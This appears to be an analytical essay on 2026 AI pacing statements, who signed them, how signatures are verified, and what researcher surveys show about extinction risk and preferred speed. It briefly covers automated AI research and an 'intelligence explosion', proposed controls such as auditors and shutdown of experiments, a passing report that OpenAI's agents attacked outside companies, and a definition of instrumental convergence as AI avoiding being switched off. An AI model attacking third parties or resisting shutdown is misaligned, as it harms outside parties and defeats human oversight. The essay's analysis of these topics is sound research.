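On 28 September, more than 20 authors published a paper about the feedback loop that worried Amodei. They included Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark, Song and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft wrote in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an "intelligence explosion" as AI systems compressing years of AI progress into months or less.

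Only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research. A company with an AI system that could do their jobs could run many copies at once, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers.

Whether the feedback loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose an improvement lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the next improvement of that size takes less than twice as much work, it will arrive sooner than the last one did. If it takes more, progress will gradually slow. Chips are another constraint, because the AI researchers would need them for experiments. Having more researchers also doesn't by itself shorten a training run that takes months.

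GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* presents an explosion as a serious possibility, not as a prediction. Its summary says that "preliminary evidence" suggests the loop could overcome such obstacles, and it attributes to "some experts" the view that AI research might be fully automated within a few years. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the authors consider an explosion far from certain. The same article also attributes to them the claim that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion, which is firmer than GovAI's summary.

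AI companies have better evidence that the automation of AI research has begun than they have about where it leads. Anthropic, assessing its own work, reported that in August its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI, also assessing its own work, reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

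Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. METR later estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast. That estimate is higher, perhaps because AI also helps people with the work they still lead. Doubling the speed is a large change, but far smaller than compressing years of work into months. Many AI researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, so the authors' eminence does not show that the field agrees with them.

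Chan and colleagues are more confident that governments should prepare. They want companies to report how much of their research is automated and how fast they are progressing, with auditors inside the companies to supervise them. They also suggest a limit on how fast capabilities grow, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and tools for verifying international agreements. These proposals supply much of the detail missing from the July statement. Pachocki, Clark and Song put their names to both.

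They argue for acting quickly because the chance to intervene may disappear once an explosion starts. This is a good reason to measure automation now, which takes few resources and would be useful even if progress turns out to be slow. It is a weaker reason for a speed limit, which could delay valuable science if the danger is not real. They also warn that an explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Unfortunately, a government that believes this has reason to race as well as to negotiate.

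### Open-weight models and the charge of self-interest

Microsoft's July letter defending open-weight models is compatible with the pacing statement, but the tools for pacing could easily affect open-weight developers. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), nobody can recall all the copies. A government that wanted to restrict such a model would have to act before its release, which could hurt companies whose products depend on open models.

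Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported "deliberate pacing" and Amodei's independent auditors, but he also wanted open and closed models to thrive and did not want a handful of organisations to control AI. He can hold both positions while the rules cover only a few frontier models and open models remain behind them. If an open model reached the frontier, he would have to choose between pacing and openness.

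Some critics suspect that companies want pacing to protect themselves. The investor Michael Burry called Amodei's proposal self-serving, arguing that competitors were catching up fast and a slowdown would benefit the companies in front. He added that talk of dangerous AI is useful hype before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft papers for a possible share sale. Altman, however, ruled out a sale of OpenAI's shares in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given concerns about AI safety. Musk also had a commercial reason to be friendly to Anthropic, which was a major customer of his data centres.

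In 2023, critics suspected the opposite, that a cap on the most capable models would let companies trailing OpenAI catch up. Either suspicion could be right, depending on the rules. Expensive audits are harder on small companies, which have less revenue, and limits on open-weight models would remove some of the leaders' cheapest competition. The July statement is too vague to tell whom it would favour. Amodei's plan includes both a limit on the leaders and new costs for every frontier company, so its effect on competition would depend on the details.

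David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected that if Anthropic and OpenAI have dangerous unreleased models, they should slow down themselves and not seek special treatment from regulators. He told them, "You guys are the frontier." The signers' fourth step is a partial answer, because other companies might overtake the two if only they slowed down. But if Sacks is right about how far ahead they are, they could slow down for a while without losing their lead, and Altman has said that they needn't wait for a law before starting.

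### What an insider's signature shows

Employees of AI companies know things that other experts don't, because they use models before release and see how much of their colleagues' work those models do. When many of them report that progress is accelerating, outsiders should take this seriously, especially since most of the internal evidence is unpublished.

Employees of AI companies are also an unusual group. People who think powerful AI is a fantasy rarely take jobs building it, and employees work with colleagues who expect it soon. Many of them presumably own shares in their company, so whether signing serves their financial interest depends on the policy. A slowdown that reduced the company's value would cost them money, but one that mainly restrained its rivals might make them richer.

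Support also varied widely between companies. The researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, divided each company's number of signers on the evening of 28 July by its LinkedIn headcount and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. LinkedIn's headcounts are rough and include many people who do no AI research. The organisers may also have had more contacts at Anthropic, and they seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Still, the differences are consistent with people signing more readily when their chief executive has signed.

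An ordinary employee's signature on the pacing statement is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than a signature on the 2024 letter, which criticised the signers' own employers. Resigning can be an even greater sacrifice. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". His departure is strong evidence that he believed this, though he could still be wrong.

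AI company employees' knowledge is most useful for judging what current models can do and how much research they already perform. It is less useful for predicting an intelligence explosion, because nobody has observed one and it depends on how much harder research becomes. AI researchers have no special expertise on whether the US and China could agree to slow down.

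## Who signs, and what signatories say they meant

Vie McCoy and Micah Carroll, who both work at OpenAI, signed the 2026 pacing statement. McCoy opposes stopping AI development and promised to fight to keep a pause from becoming permanent. Carroll thinks people may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Mowshowitz reprinted both comments. Both could sign because the statement asked only for the tools needed to slow down, but readers could not tell from the names alone how much the two disagree.

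### What early signers of the pause letter wanted

In spring 2023, two computer science students at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signers of that year's pause letter why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They sent 143 emails, to the first 100 signers with public addresses and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. The students asked for half-hour interviews and offered online questionnaires to those too busy to talk. They received 37 contributions, about one for every four emails, and spoke to 21 people.

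Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed would "actually expect a six-month pause". Even Tegmark, the letter's organiser, hadn't expected companies to stop.

Signatories were more divided on whether they wanted a pause than on whether they expected one. Struckman and Kupiec write that many interviewees identified with the call for a pause, while "more than a few" thought six months was unrealistic or the wrong step. They quote interviewees but don't give counts. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer hadn't read all of it.

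The signers also wanted very different policies. Perilli wanted regulators to be able to examine training data and methods, but he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, who works on software quality, thought nobody could safely develop AI more powerful than GPT-4. He thought even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to try.

Most signatories signed to get attention. Some wanted to reach AI developers, and Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, said a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, thought the letter's request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but expected the famous signatories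 to give the letter public impact.

A large majority of the signers who responded did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. They talked more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. But all of them thought AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left AI entirely to the free market. In this group, signing reliably indicated concern about the pace of AI, but not support for a six-month pause or fear of extinction.

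The study was coursework and has not been peer reviewed. Struckman and Kupiec admit that the sample was tiny and biased, and it leans towards MIT. People who replied may also have had more complicated reasons than those who ignored the email, since someone who simply wanted a pause had less to explain. Most of the interviews were in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism of the letter, so some signers may have played down their original hopes. All the interviewees approved how the students presented them, which makes misquotation unlikely but also gave them a chance to tidy up their views.

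The two students later summarised their findings in a computing magazine. That article covers the same 37 responses, so it doesn't independently confirm the findings. It describes all 37 people as signatories, but the full paper includes an interview with Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft executive who had not signed.

### How organisers check names

Early readers of the pause letter couldn't be sure that the people listed had signed it. The Future of Life Institute told Vice that it had verified every signer through direct communication, but the early list included fake signatures from people impersonating Altman, LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, adds Bill Gates and, apparently, the rapper Ja Rule. The institute said it had removed Altman's name and tightened its checks, but the name reappeared after publication.

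The Future of Life Institute then stopped displaying new names until its vetting could catch up. It now says it checks the email address behind every published signature, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review the rest. It labels a signature "verified" only after contacting the signer directly or finding a public declaration that they signed. The label is useful because an email check shows only that someone controls an address, and that person could still have entered a false name or job title.

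A work email address is better evidence, because an employer has usually established who the person is. The Center for AI Safety required signers of its 2023 extinction statement to confirm their work addresses. For a list of employees, such as the pacing statement's, a message to a company address can confirm that a signer is real and eligible.

Readers of the pacing statement rely heavily on such checks. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July has 1,134 signers, 267 of them shown only as "Anonymous" with an employer's name. The organisers may know more about the signers than they display. One OpenAI employee said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers preferred to show his online pseudonym, roon.

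A list as long as the 2025 superintelligence statement's is much harder to check by hand. On the statement's website, the organizers ask signers to help judge whether other signers are genuine. Signers can easily spot a fake signature in the name of a public figure such as Xi Jinping, but they would probably miss one in the name of a schoolteacher they don't know.

### Why totals for the same letter differ

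Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the 2023 pause letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. In September 2023, The Guardian gave the total as more than 30,000. The Future of Life Institute's page showed 33,705 in February 2026 but 31,810 later that year.

The biggest gap most likely arose because 50,000 people submitted their names and the institute published only those that passed its checks. It kept collecting signatures after it stopped displaying them, so the two numbers could easily have differed. The fall in 2026 suggests that it deleted some names, perhaps because it no longer considered them valid or because the signers asked it to.

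Totals for the pacing statement differ mostly because the list was growing by the hour. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 names in a copy from 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the same day, and Mowshowitz gave 1,224. Anyone who calculates the share of staff who signed should therefore say when they counted the signers.

### What share of eligible staff signed?

The pacing statement was open to employees of frontier AI companies, so an outsider can estimate how many people could have signed. The table uses the 28 July copy of the statement and the same LinkedIn headcounts as Andrew Trask. His figures are slightly higher because he counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name.

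| Company | Signers | LinkedIn headcount | Share who signed | Share in support if one supporter in five signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 9% |
| All three | 1,054 | 26,259 | 4.0% | 20% |

The last column is an illustration, since nobody knows what fraction of supporters signed. Let *s* be the share of staff who support the statement and *p* the share of those supporters who signed. If nobody signed without supporting it, then:

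share who signed = *s* × *p*

The share of staff who supported the statement must be at least as large as the share who signed it, which at Anthropic was 9.6%. If half of the supporters signed, support was 19%, and if only a tenth did, it was 96%. Supporters could therefore have been anything from a small minority to almost all of the staff.

People who didn't sign may have disagreed, but they may also have been worried about their careers, too busy, or unaware of the statement. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, mention that employees had circulated the petition before its release, so people with fewer contacts among the organisers may not have seen it in time. The list grew by 90 names between the copy of 28 July and Mowshowitz's count. Treating a missing name on the 28th as disagreement would have been wrong for nearly all of those 90 people.

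Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Staff at Anthropic signed at about five times the rate of staff at Google DeepMind. That could mean that support was five times as common at Anthropic, or that support was equal but Anthropic's supporters were five times as likely to sign. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which makes the second explanation more plausible. Both support and willingness to sign were probably higher at Anthropic.

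Even the minimum is approximate, because LinkedIn's headcounts are rough. The figure for Google DeepMind is the least reliable, because most of its signers are listed only under "Google" and at least one is from Google Cloud, while the headcount appears to cover only DeepMind. Its true minimum is therefore probably below 1.9%. Some people will also sign a text they mostly disagree with, as some signers of the pause letter did, although this seems less likely for a short statement with one modest request.

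The 4% figure also doesn't describe the whole industry. Metz and Ghaffary report signers from nearly a dozen firms. Meta had 62, but dividing that number by its entire workforce would reveal little, since most of its employees don't work on frontier AI.

### Fields, countries and overlap between letters

Besides researchers, the signers of the pacing statement include a recruiter, a content producer and someone who sells to the public sector. These three were eligible to sign, but few readers would count them as AI experts. The list gives each signer's employer but not their country.

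Struckman and Kupiec, two students, interviewed people living on five continents about the pause letter, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. The interviews don't show how common each group was among the signatories, because the students chose whom to email partly by whose addresses they could find.

The lists of signatories only partly overlap. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed both the 2024 letter on the right to warn and the 2026 pacing statement. Jacob Coxon signed the pacing statement while at Anthropic, about six weeks before he resigned. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter but were not among the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement when it appeared, according to Fortune (2023). Musk had signed the far more demanding pause letter two months earlier, so his absence doesn't mean he was unconcerned.

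Some people signed more than one letter, so adding the letters' totals together would count them twice. Avoiding this would require matching names across the lists, which is difficult when two people share a name and impossible when a signer is anonymous.

### Wording that more people can sign

Organisers usually want as many important names as they can get, and a weaker request attracts more of them. But each signature then reveals less about the signatory, as McCoy's and Carroll's comments illustrate.

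Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the pacing statement conceded too much. The statement opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future, though this is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, officials would close it immediately.

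He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". A reader might take it to mean that current models sometimes escape and hack other companies, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. Soares wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signers and that the drafters were right to leave it out.

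Mowshowitz thinks the drafters could not have made the text stronger without losing signers. He may be right, but outsiders can't easily tell because they saw only one version. The drafters could have tested his claim by showing different wordings to random groups of employees and comparing how many were willing to sign.

He also thinks the drafters were trying to appeal to the White House when they described their request as building on existing work to monitor new models. If he is right, that wording is poor evidence of how well the signers thought the monitoring was going.

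A strong demand can attract a broad group if its terms are vague enough. The Center for AI Safety called the signers of the 2025 superintelligence statement the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The signers asked for a prohibition, but the conditions for lifting it could be accepted both by someone who never wants superintelligence and by someone who wants it in ten years.

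More specific wording doesn't guarantee that signatories agree with a statement. The 2023 pause letter made a fairly concrete request, and some people signed it even though they thought the request was wrong. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he had signed because he agreed on average. In a long letter, readers can't tell which parts a signer would defend. The extinction statement is a single sentence, so readers learn much less from a signature on it, but they can more safely assume that the signer meant it.

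Organisers could avoid some of this by letting people endorse each clause separately, much as attendees voted on the Asilomar principles in 2017. They would learn far more about what signatories believe, but would no longer have a single large signature count to give journalists.

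## Surveys of AI researchers on risk and on the speed of progress

Signing an open letter means accepting its whole text, but a survey respondent can put a 5% chance on human extinction, ask for more safety research and still want AI to advance faster. Many researchers hold mixed views like this. In the AI Impacts surveys, the longest-running series, about seven in ten respondents want society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but only about a third would prefer slower progress.

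### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers almost the same questions four times. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (about 21%) replied. In 2022 it wrote to about 4,300, and 738 (17%) replied.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which added authors from four more venues. In October 2023, the team emailed 20,066 addresses, about 1,600 of which didn't work, and received 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses. The invitations described the subject vaguely and did not mention risk. The team offered $50 because researchers in a small trial had replied much more often when offered money.

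The fourth survey, from December 2024, had a response rate of only about 10%. According to Portfolio, 2,052 researchers replied, but AI Impacts had invited some of them by mistake and left them out. AI Impacts announced the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That is presumably an error, since the 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents.

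AI Impacts gave most questions to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it. Critics have sometimes mistaken the smaller number of answers to some questions for people skipping uncomfortable ones.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

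In 2023, AI Impacts asked about outcomes as bad as human extinction in two ways. In one, respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will someday exist. They then divided a 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance.

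For the other question, respondents gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| Cause named in the 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
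| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in early January 2024 reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines were misleading because 5% was the median of a very wide range of answers, not a figure that researchers agreed on. It also covered outcomes other than extinction, as Grace concedes, and some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

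About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists put at least a 5% chance on an extremely good one. A researcher's optimism about AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they think it could be disastrous.

The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in both 2016 and 2022, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. By the 2024 survey, the median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose own estimate is at least 10%, calls that number absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

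However, researchers' views changed less than this doubling suggests. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. The 2023 results imply that roughly 44–48% did so across the three versions combined, compared with 51% in 2024. The mean for the basic version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

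Forecasts of when AI will match people have changed more. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2061. That date was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. People who expect the technology sooner think there is less time to make it safe, but they don't necessarily think it is more dangerous.

### More safety research, but no agreement on speed

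In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it did, and 72% thought so in 2024. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than making systems more capable. Its examples ranged from making algorithms easier to understand to policy research on how to spread AI's benefits. Adding research on bias to the list for some respondents barely changed the answers.

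This is strong support, but the request was easy to support because the question did not mention what society would have to give up, and some respondents may work on research that fits the definition. Their answers to a more demanding question were less clear. AI Impacts summarised Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

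AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years "would make you feel ...". They had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster | 38.4% | 34% |

The group that wanted AI to slow down did not grow between the two surveys, but more of its members wanted a large slowdown. The group that wanted faster progress shrank slightly. Neither slower nor faster progress had majority support in either year, so campaigners on each side can quote an accurate figure that makes the other side look unpopular.

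Preferring slower progress is also different from supporting a law or a pause. Many people oppose slowing down because they expect rival companies or countries to carry on, but the survey question asked respondents to ignore this. A respondent could want the whole world to slow down and still object to the United States doing so alone. Surveys need separate questions to measure researchers' views on particular rules.

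The phrase "current speed" also makes it difficult to compare answers over time. If AI progress speeds up, a researcher who still prefers the 2023 pace has to switch from "current speed" to "somewhat slower". A stable share for "slower" could therefore mean that some researchers got used to a faster pace.

AI Impacts published the 2024 answers more than 18 months after respondents gave them. They answered before OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in July 2026 and before Anthropic and OpenAI made their claims about how much research their models now do.

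### What the people who didn't reply might think

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 never answered. A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Let *r* be the share of invited people who reply, and *p* the share of those who prefer slower progress. If nobody who stayed silent agrees with them, the share among everyone invited is *rp*. If everyone who stayed silent agrees, it is *rp* + (1 − *r*). So:

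*rp* ≤ share of all invited who prefer slower progress ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*)

In 2023, about 15% of the invited researchers replied (*r* = 0.15), and about 35% of those who replied preferred slower progress (*p* = 0.35). From the replies alone, we know only that between about 5% and 90% of all invited researchers preferred slower progress. The lower limit (0.15 × 0.35 ≈ 0.05) assumes that none of those who didn't reply held this view, and the upper limit (0.05 + 0.85 = 0.90) assumes that all of them did.

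The gap between the limits is always 1 − *r*, whatever the question. It was 85 percentage points in 2023 and about 90 in 2024. It is even wider for a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). That survey had about 53% more respondents than AI Impacts' 2023 survey but a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, so the gap is 96 points. Having more respondents reduces random error, but it does nothing about the opinions of people who didn't reply. (Grace also considers the UCL survey's methods worse in most other ways. As she runs a competing survey, readers may want to discount that verdict.)

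These limits assume that all the researchers who didn't reply have the same opinion, which is implausible. For most of the invited researchers to prefer slower progress, about 53% of those who didn't reply would have to prefer it, compared with 35% of those who did. If the two groups differed by no more than 10 points, a minority of between about 27% and 44% of all invited researchers would prefer slower progress.

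AI Impacts has some evidence that the researchers who answered its survey are similar to those who didn't. The usual worry is that researchers who fear AI are more likely to answer a survey about its future, so Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because of strong fears, and their median probability for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in these effects, which suggests that safety researchers were a small minority.

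Few people quit when they saw the alarming questions, either. About 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried. This worst-case reasoning, also used above, is reassuring here because so few people dropped out, but it can't offer the same reassurance about the 85% who never started.

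Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates. Women, however, were about two-thirds as likely to take part as researchers in general. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, so a perfectly balanced sample might have shown more concern.

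A few researchers decline surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined explain why. Only 12 did, and two feared what others would do with the results, such as arguing for slower AI progress. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll that suggests about 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their views. If that were true of the 2023 survey, and none of those people wanted slower progress, the share of researchers who wanted it would fall from 35% to about 32%.

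This is fairly good evidence that the 5% median did not result from worried researchers being more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence about speed, because researchers who agree on the chance of disaster can still disagree about how fast AI should advance. I estimate that about a third of the invited researchers preferred slower progress, give or take perhaps ten percentage points.

### How wording changes the result

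Proposals to prioritise AI safety, slow AI progress and halt it attract very different levels of support. In a single AI Impacts survey, 72% supported more safety research and 34% supported slower progress, so the gap isn't due to different samples.

The 2025 report of AAAI's *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* includes a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. About 70% disagreed that researchers should halt work aimed at AGI (roughly human-level AI) until there is a way to fully control such systems.

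Surprisingly, 30% did not oppose the proposed halt, although only 9% of AI Impacts' respondents had chosen "much slower" progress, a far milder option, a few months earlier. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, while the halt covered only research aimed at AGI. Most academics don't do such research, so many of them could support a halt without expecting to stop their own work. People also tend to agree somewhat more when asked to agree or disagree with a single statement than when they choose from a range of options.

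Some of the 70% may have rejected the halt because they thought that nobody will ever fully control human-level AI, so the halt would last forever. They might have accepted a halt of two years, or one that ended when the risk was acceptably low. In the same survey, 77% gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The AAAI result is good evidence that researchers oppose one strict proposal, but much weaker evidence that they are happy with the current pace.

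In Cybernews's October 2026 survey, almost 40% of respondents wanted the most powerful models to advance more slowly, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and about a quarter wanted to keep the current pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In total, about 55% supported either slowing or pausing.

| Survey | Option | Share who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | More priority for safety research | 72% |
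| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Slower progress, including much slower | 34% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Much slower progress | 9% |
| AAAI, 2025 | Halt to AGI research until full control is possible | about 30% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Slower development of the most powerful models | almost 40% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Temporary pause | 15.7% |

Part of the change from 34% to 55% is probably a rapid shift in opinion, because Cybernews ran its survey a few weeks after Amodei called for slower progress and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But the question and the sample may also explain some of it. Cybernews asked about the most powerful models, which most researchers don't build, and accepted people who had only contributed to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). Repeating the AI Impacts question would be a much better test of how much opinion has changed.

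Wording also affects estimates of risk. In both 2022 and 2023, respondents who read about "human inability to control" AI gave a higher mean probability of extinction or disempowerment than those who read only about "future AI advances". The second group's estimate should have been at least as high, because losing control of AI is just one way AI advances could lead to disaster. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the most likely explanation is that describing a particular way for things to go wrong makes disaster easier to imagine.

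Researchers' estimates also depend on the format of the question. In 2023, respondents who had to divide 100% among five outcomes gave the worst one a mean of 9%, just over half the 16.2% mean for a separate question about extinction or disempowerment. The mean for the worst outcome had fallen from 14% in 2022, while the mean for the separate question had risen slightly from 15.7%. A journalist who cited only the five-outcome question could have reported that researchers were becoming much less worried, even though answers to the other question had barely changed.

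Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. When the organisers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, the estimates were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be affected so strongly, since someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% has little reason to write 5%. Still, it would be unwise to base policy on the difference between estimates of 5% and 10%.

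Survey results can depend heavily on how "catastrophe" is defined. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and civil society. They judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on the current path, and five that likely even if people took reasonable, cost-effective precautions. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (about what Hurricane Katrina caused), or comparable harm. The experts specialise in AI risk, so the results can't show that AI researchers in general are more worried than AI Impacts found.

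In the UCL survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one, Portfolio reports. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5% or 10% for the chance of extinction, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about problems they see every day. AI Impacts' respondents seem to have similar priorities. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

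### How the order of questions matters

Survey respondents answer each question with the previous ones still in mind. In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two and rated how serious that would be. Immediately afterwards, they chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

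People who have just been thinking about extinction will probably be more inclined to favor slowing down than people who have been thinking about new medicines. The wording also encourages that answer, because the question was what to do "about risks from advanced AI", whereas AI Impacts asked what would make people optimistic. There was also no option for a temporary pause, so someone who supported the six-month pause proposed in 2023 had to choose between slowing down, which was weaker than what they wanted, and an indefinite pause, which was much stronger.

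AI Impacts tries to limit such effects. In its 2023 survey, half of the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was first mentioned. The separate question about extinction or disempowerment came at the end, so it couldn't affect earlier answers.

The order of the questions may help explain a large gap between two forecasts in the 2023 survey. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give them the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Before the question about occupations, respondents had considered when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.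 Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Grace and colleagues don't know how much of the gap this explains, because the questions also differed in other ways.

The survey organisers did use a randomised comparison to measure the effect of another choice, how to phrase a forecasting question. They asked some respondents in which year high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and the combined answer was 17 years away. They gave others a set of future years and asked for the probability by each, which put the 50% point 34 years away. Organisers could test questions about speed in the same way, by randomly placing them before or after questions about extinction.

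### Why researchers disagree, and how they misjudge each other

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction.) Field found that many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

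Field's finding suggests that some researchers dismiss the risk without knowing the main arguments for it, but it doesn't show that learning them would change their minds. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some of the others may have looked at the subject briefly and decided it wasn't worth more of their time. Familiarity also appears to matter less in AI Impacts' results than in Field's. Respondents who had barely thought about machines smarter than people gave the same 5% median probability of disaster as the whole group, and those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities.

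Unfamiliarity is only part of the explanation, because 78% of the experts Field surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But that statement is so mild that a researcher could agree with it and still not want any AI research to slow down.

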